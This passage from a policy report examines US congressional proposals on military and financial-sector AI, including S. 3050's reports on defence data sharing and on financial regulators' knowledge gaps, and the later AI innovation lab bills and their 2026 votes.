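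Members of Congress have continued to propose work on the problem. In July 2025 Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii filed an amendment on AI reliability research for defence (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, a routine step for a filed amendment that does not show whether Congress supported it. DefenseScoop reported that an earlier Senate amendment, to the fiscal 2025 act, would have required a centre of excellence for AI-enabled weapons, but the negotiated text let the Secretary decide whether to create one.

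In 2026, Senators Christopher Coons and Jack Reed proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act*, which would set requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons and other military AI. DeSilver, in *Senate seeks to expand, restrict AI use with Department of Defense*, describes it as potentially the first statutory framework for buying, testing and using such systems. Section 1544 had already put a process for checking the department's AI into law, so "first" is too strong for testing. The bill would go further than section 1545, though, by regulating how the department reviews its systems rather than only requiring it to study them.

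### The report on data sharing

Section 6 of S. 3050 would have given the Secretary of Defense 180 days to report on ways to improve data sharing, interoperability and data quality across the department. Interoperability means that one organisation's systems can use another's data without someone converting it by hand.

Military AI depends on all three. Suppose the Air Force and the Navy fly the same type of aircraft and want a model that predicts engine failures. If they don't share their records, the model has fewer failures to learn from. If they do, but one service counts engine hours and the other counts take-offs, the model may learn the difference in how they keep records instead of the signs of engine wear. The coastal case also has a data quality problem, because the log does not distinguish an officer's judgement from an automatic entry by the dispatch program. A label showing who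 or what made each entry might have prevented the loop.

The Secretary would have had to describe the "policies, practices, and cultural barriers" behind poor data sharing. A policy barrier might be a classification rule that keeps useful records on a separate network. Cultural barriers are harder to remove by order. For example, a commander may withhold accurate readiness figures because headquarters could use them to criticise the unit, and a new database would not remove that concern. The report would also have had to cover the effects of poor sharing on efficiency and on joint decisions by the services.

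The bill also required a review of existing efforts to centralise data, "such as the AVANA program". The drafters meant Advana, the department's main data analysis platform, which grew out of work on the department's financial records and came under the CDAO. Gathering data on one platform makes it easier to find but does not correct inconsistent records.

The report would also have included a detailed assessment of how the department had carried out its 2020 data strategy and the "data decrees" that Deputy Secretary Hicks issued in 2021. The decrees directed the department's components to treat data as a shared resource, list it in common catalogues and make it available in forms that other systems could read. The assessment would have been partly out of date, because the department replaced the 2020 strategy with a new one for data, analytics and AI on 2 November 2023, about two weeks after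 Rounds introduced S. 3050.

For the remaining items, the Secretary would have had to set out near-, mid- and long-term efforts, provide a detailed plan for a data-sharing strategy that supports military AI, and recommend any help the department needed from Congress. As with section 5, the bill required only a document, so the department would not have had to carry out the plan.

### Control over data without the report

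The conference report (H. Rept. 118-301) left out the Senate's section on data sharing, so the final act did not require a report on the subject. Lack of interest in the House was probably not the reason, since DefenseScoop reported in 2023 that members of the House Armed Services Committee doubted the services were integrating their data fast enough, and that Congress wanted an update on a joint "data integration layer". The negotiators may have thought other data provisions in the act made another report unnecessary.

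Section 1521, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023), is the closest of these. It allows the CDAO, on the Secretary's behalf, to "access and control" any data that a component of the department collects, acquires, accesses or uses, consistent with an earlier law. Section 1544 required guidance on how the CDAO should use that authority. A service that refused to share its engine records would therefore have had a weaker legal position after December 2023.

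The section also created a governing council under the CDAO. Its listed members include senior officials for policy, research, acquisition, intelligence and information technology, but not the director of operational test and evaluation. The council must meet at least twice each fiscal year, and its duties include running a scorecard on the data decrees. It had to report on its activities to the Secretary and the congressional defense committees by 19 June 2024 and at least every 18 months after that. Those reports could give Congress some of the information that section 6 would have covered.

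Section 1521 gives the CDAO the power to obtain records, but does not ensure that they are accurate or compatible. It also does not require an explanation of why components withhold data or a plan for supplying AI systems with better data. For access alone, it is probably more useful than another report, because the CDAO can use it to obtain data from a reluctant component. Unlike section 1521, section 6 would have required a diagnosis of problems with data quality.

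The difficulties continued after the law passed. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1527 of the same act required policies for a unified strategy on datalinks, the connections that carry information between aircraft, ships and other equipment, and the December 2025 act required an annual report on it. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum again ordered the department's components to comply with the data decrees, almost five years after Hicks issued them.

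## The reports required of financial regulators

Section 3 was the only part of S. 3050 unrelated to defence. It would have required five financial regulators to report to Congress, within 90 days of enactment, on their own "gap in knowledge" about AI. It would have placed no duties on banks, credit unions or AI developers.

### Five agencies and five reports

The Federal Reserve Board supervises the companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the state-chartered banks outside that system. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises federal credit unions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer finance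 law and examines banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, as well as some nonbank lenders. In March 2021, these five agencies jointly asked the public how financial firms were using AI.

The list leaves out the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, brokers and investment advisers, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives. Congress would therefore have learned little from these reports about trading algorithms or automated investment advice.

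The U.S. Senate text requires "each of" the five agencies to submit a report on "its" gap in knowledge, so there would have been five reports, all going to the Senate banking committee and the House Financial Services Committee. Some summaries misdescribe this duty. Tech Policy Press's tracker describes a single report on which the agencies collaborate, and the official summary refers to "certain financial entities", which a reader could take to mean banks. The drafters probably caused some of the confusion, because the bill's long title and the section's heading both refer to "a report".

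The deadline would have limited what the agencies could find out. A federal agency that wants to survey ten or more firms ordinarily needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and the two public comment periods in that process alone total 90 days. The reports would mostly have described what examiners already knew, which would have made it hard to identify gaps in the agencies' knowledge.

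Section 3 also does not define AI. The bill's only AI definition covers "foundational" models, a term the section does not use. If one agency had counted a decades-old statistical credit score as AI while another counted only newer machine learning, Congress could not have compared their figures.

### One loan model and six topics

Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets buys a model that approves or refuses personal loans. The OCC examines the bank, the CFPB checks that it follows consumer law, the Federal Reserve supervises its parent company, and the FDIC insures its deposits. The NCUA does not oversee this bank, but a credit union could buy the same model.

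The first of the six topics was which tasks AI most often assists with or completes at the firms an agency regulates. All five agencies would have had to consider lending under this topic. The wording covers both models that advise loan officers and models that reject applicants on their own, but it would not have required the agencies to count them separately. The difference matters to applicants because someone rejected by a model alone may have no person to appeal to.

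The second topic was governance standards for the agency's own AI and for its oversight of AI elsewhere. The OCC and the Federal Reserve could have cited their 2011 guidance on model risk, under which banks should have people independent of a model's developers test and challenge it. The CFPB could have cited the rule that lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. Both standards apply to today's AI, though neither was written with it in mind. Gorfine (2025), a witness at a House hearing on AI in finance, likewise said that existing legal frameworks have long governed how financial firms adopt new technology. Another witness, Lee (2025), stressed the harm when those safeguards fall short. Developers often train models on inaccurate or discriminatory information, and Lee argued that this puts marginalised groups at higher risk of wrong decisions about credit and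 home ownership.

Under the third topic, each agency would have described any further legal powers it might need. An examiner may find that only the vendor knows how a loan model works. The banking agencies can examine companies that provide certain services to banks, but the NCUA has no such power over credit unions' vendors, so its report could have been the most useful of the five on this point.

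The fourth topic was areas where AI might create overlapping regulatory issues between agencies. Suppose a bank's lending model predicts defaults best when it uses 400 facts about each applicant, including shopping habits. The OCC and the FDIC have reason to welcome the accuracy, because bad loans weaken the bank. The CFPB may object that the bank cannot tell a refused applicant which facts counted. If the bank drops most of the facts, it can explain its decisions better, but more of its borrowers may default. Congress would have needed to hear both sides to resolve this conflict, but the section had each agency report separately and did not require anyone to reconcile the reports.

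The fifth topic was the agency's own use of AI, its plans for the next three years, and their effect on budgets and staff. This would apply to the loan model indirectly, if the OCC wanted software to search thousands of the bank's loan decisions for suspicious patterns. The sixth topic was the money or other resources the agency needed to oversee AI and to use it. For the loan model, the OCC might have needed a few specialists who could test it instead of relying on the vendor's documents.

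Most of these topics call for a description of current practice or a request for powers and money. An agency could have answered all six without admitting to many gaps in its knowledge. The third, fourth and sixth topics would still have given the committees a basis for legislation.

The section did not require the agencies to include confidential supervisory information, meaning what examiners learn inside a bank, or non-public material about decisions still under discussion. The OCC could have reported that many large banks used AI for lending without naming one whose model had failed an examination. Confidentiality protects banks from a loss of confidence and encourages them to be frank with examiners. But the exemption also let an agency leave out its best evidence of a problem, although the section did not bar it from giving the committees anonymous totals.

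### Left out of the defence act

It is unclear why the conferees left the section out of the FY2024 NDAA. Joint explanatory statements often record only that one chamber had a provision and that the agreement omits it.

On 30 July 2024 the same four senators reintroduced the text as S. 4870, U.S. Congress' *To require reports on artificial intelligence regulation in the financial services industry* (2024). The agencies, the six topics and the 90-day deadline were unchanged. The long title now correctly referred to "reports", and this time the Senate sent the bill to its banking committee, which oversees those agencies. Akin's *Rounds Unveils Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Policy Roadmap* lists it as the *Increasing AI Transparency in Financial Services Act*.

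Senator Mike Rounds intended his amendment of the same name for the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2025. Mintz's *Senator Rounds (R-SD) Unveils Five AI Bills for Congress to Consider* (2024) said his stand-alone AI bills were very unlikely to pass Congress, but that those positioned as amendments to must-pass legislation had a possible but narrow path. Neither version of the reporting requirement appears to have become law.

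### Later work on the same questions

House members were already gathering similar information less formally. According to the National Law Review, the House Financial Services Committee set up a bipartisan AI working group in January 2024 and on 18 July released *AI Innovation Explored*, a staff report based on six roundtables with federal agencies and industry. Four of its chapters cover uses of AI in capital markets, in housing and insurance, at banks and other financial firms, and in national security and illicit finance. The report covered more than section 3, including the markets that the SEC and the CFTC oversee.

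According to the ABA Banking Journal, the staff report recommended that the committee make sure regulators had "the appropriate focus and tools" to oversee new AI products. A roundtable is less useful than a statutory report for finding out whether they do, because officials at a roundtable can choose what to bring up and don't have to put a shortage of staff or powers in writing.

Patrick McHenry, the committee's Republican chair, and Maxine Waters, its senior Democrat, then proposed a bill (H.R. 10262) that would have required regulators to produce four reports (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). One would have covered the risks and benefits of AI for banks and credit unions, and another its use in protecting the financial system from national security threats. The reports would have gone further than section 3 because they had to include regulatory proposals and recommendations for legislation.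 But McHenry was about to leave Congress, and only weeks of the session remained. Congress Docket's *AI Act of 2024* shows no action on the bill after its introduction and referral to committee on 26 November.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, addressed part of section 3 in a May 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services*. It found that regulators mostly oversaw AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. The clearest gaps were at the NCUA, whose guidance on model risk was too limited to show credit unions how to manage AI models. The NCUA still lacked the power to examine credit unions' technology vendors. The GAO had urged Congress in 2015 to consider granting it that power. The GAO also found that the agencies used AI for tasks such as spotting errors and outliers in data, while staff made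 the decisions.

These findings relate to the second, third and fifth topics of section 3, and they come from an outside auditor, which has less reason than an agency to play down a weakness. The vendor problem had been on record for eight years when Rounds introduced S. 3050, and Congress had not acted on it. That is a reason to doubt that another report alone would have changed much.

Congress has continued to address AI in finance. House Resolution 1007, from January 2026, states that automated decisions do not relieve firms of their duties under anti-discrimination law. It also calls on regulators to understand whether AI leads financial firms to act alike, which could worsen a market fall. In October 2025, senators again used the defence bill to seek a financial report. Their version included an amendment by Ruben Gallego of Arizona that would have the Treasury's financial crimes unit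 and other regulators assess how well AI works in money-laundering investigations, according to FedScoop's *NDAA calls for Treasury-led report on AI to fight money laundering*.

### From reports to supervised testing

Two days after the senators introduced S. 4870, Rounds introduced the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act*, which took a different approach to the regulators' lack of knowledge. It would let financial firms test AI under a regulator's supervision and have the regulator learn from the results. Congress Docket's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* lists the first version as S. 4951, introduced on 1 August 2024. That version proposed "regulatory sandboxes", or controlled trials under relaxed rules, and did not advance beyond the banking committee.

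Rounds reintroduced the bill on 29 July 2025 as S. 2528, and French Hill, McHenry's successor as chair, introduced the House version, H.R. 4801. The new text, the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), replaces sandboxes with "AI Innovation Labs", in which firms could experiment "without expectation of enforcement actions". Each regulator would set up a lab or assign the work to an existing office. Firms could apply to agencies such as the SEC and the Federal Reserve, according to Mass Insider (2026), so the bill covers markets that section 3 did not.

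According to the law firm Orrick (2025), a company that applies must name the rules it wants the agency to waive or modify, propose another way of meeting their purpose, and explain why it needs the alternative. The bank with the 400-fact loan model might ask not to list the main reasons for each refusal. In exchange, it could offer everyone it refuses a review by a loan officer within a week. If the agency agreed, the bank would follow that plan during the test and report its findings, and the agency would not expect to punish it for departing from the original rule.

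Regulators would learn how a real model treats real applicants, which they could not learn from a survey of current practice. But they would learn this only from firms that chose to apply, and a bank that was satisfied with its model, or worried about what a test would show, could choose not to. The five reports in section 3 would have covered ordinary use across the firms each agency regulates, though in less depth.

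Rounds argued that the labs would help "firms innovate and regulators learn" without rules that no longer fit the technology (quoted in Mintz, 2025). In statements published by the House Financial Services Committee, the bill's House sponsors presented it as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting consumers. The American Fintech Council, a trade group, also supports the bill (Crowdfund Insider, *American Fintech Council Supports House Legislation on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services*).

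Critics object to suspending rules that protect the people on whom firms would test the AI. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Statement on HFSC Passage of Disastrous AI Sandbox Legislation* (2026) called the bill a "giveaway to Big Tech and big banks" and warned of more discrimination, fraud and financial instability. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that civil rights, labour and consumer groups have also campaigned against the Senate version.

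Supporters can point to the requirement that an alternative serve the purpose of the rule it replaces. How much protection this gives depends on whether the agency can tell a good alternative from a bad one. For example, an official would have to judge whether a loan officer's review makes up for the missing reasons, or whether the officer would simply confirm the model's decision. Such judgments require expertise and staff, which section 3 would have had each agency assess. There is a good case for doing that assessment first, and the GAO's findings about the NCUA strengthen it for credit unions.

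The House committee approved H.R. 4801 on 13 May 2026 by 33 votes to 19. At the same meeting, it voted 52 to 1 for a bill requiring banking agencies to study fraud-detection technology, and 52 to 0 for another requiring a plan against the misuse of AI in finance. Members evidently agree much more readily on studies and plans than on waivers. According to the U.S. Congress record, the committee formally reported H.R. 4801 with an amendment on 24 June, leaving it awaiting action by the full House.

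In the Senate, Rounds again used a larger bill, the CLARITY Act, which covers cryptocurrency markets. The banking committee voted 15 to 9 to add his labs to the bill, according to Citizen Portal, and then approved the whole bill by the same margin on 14 May, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The American Civil Liberties Union, the AI Now Institute and others wrote to Senate leaders opposing the labs, which had become section 10509 of the bill. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) summarises their argument that exemptions from consumer law would increase the risk to people's privacy, financial security and access to credit and other opportunities.

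On 15 September the Senate failed to advance the CLARITY Act, with Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The dispute was mainly about cryptocurrency, so the vote is poor evidence of what senators think of the AI labs. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that the procedural vote was 49 to 50 and that the bill was still awaiting action on 22 October.
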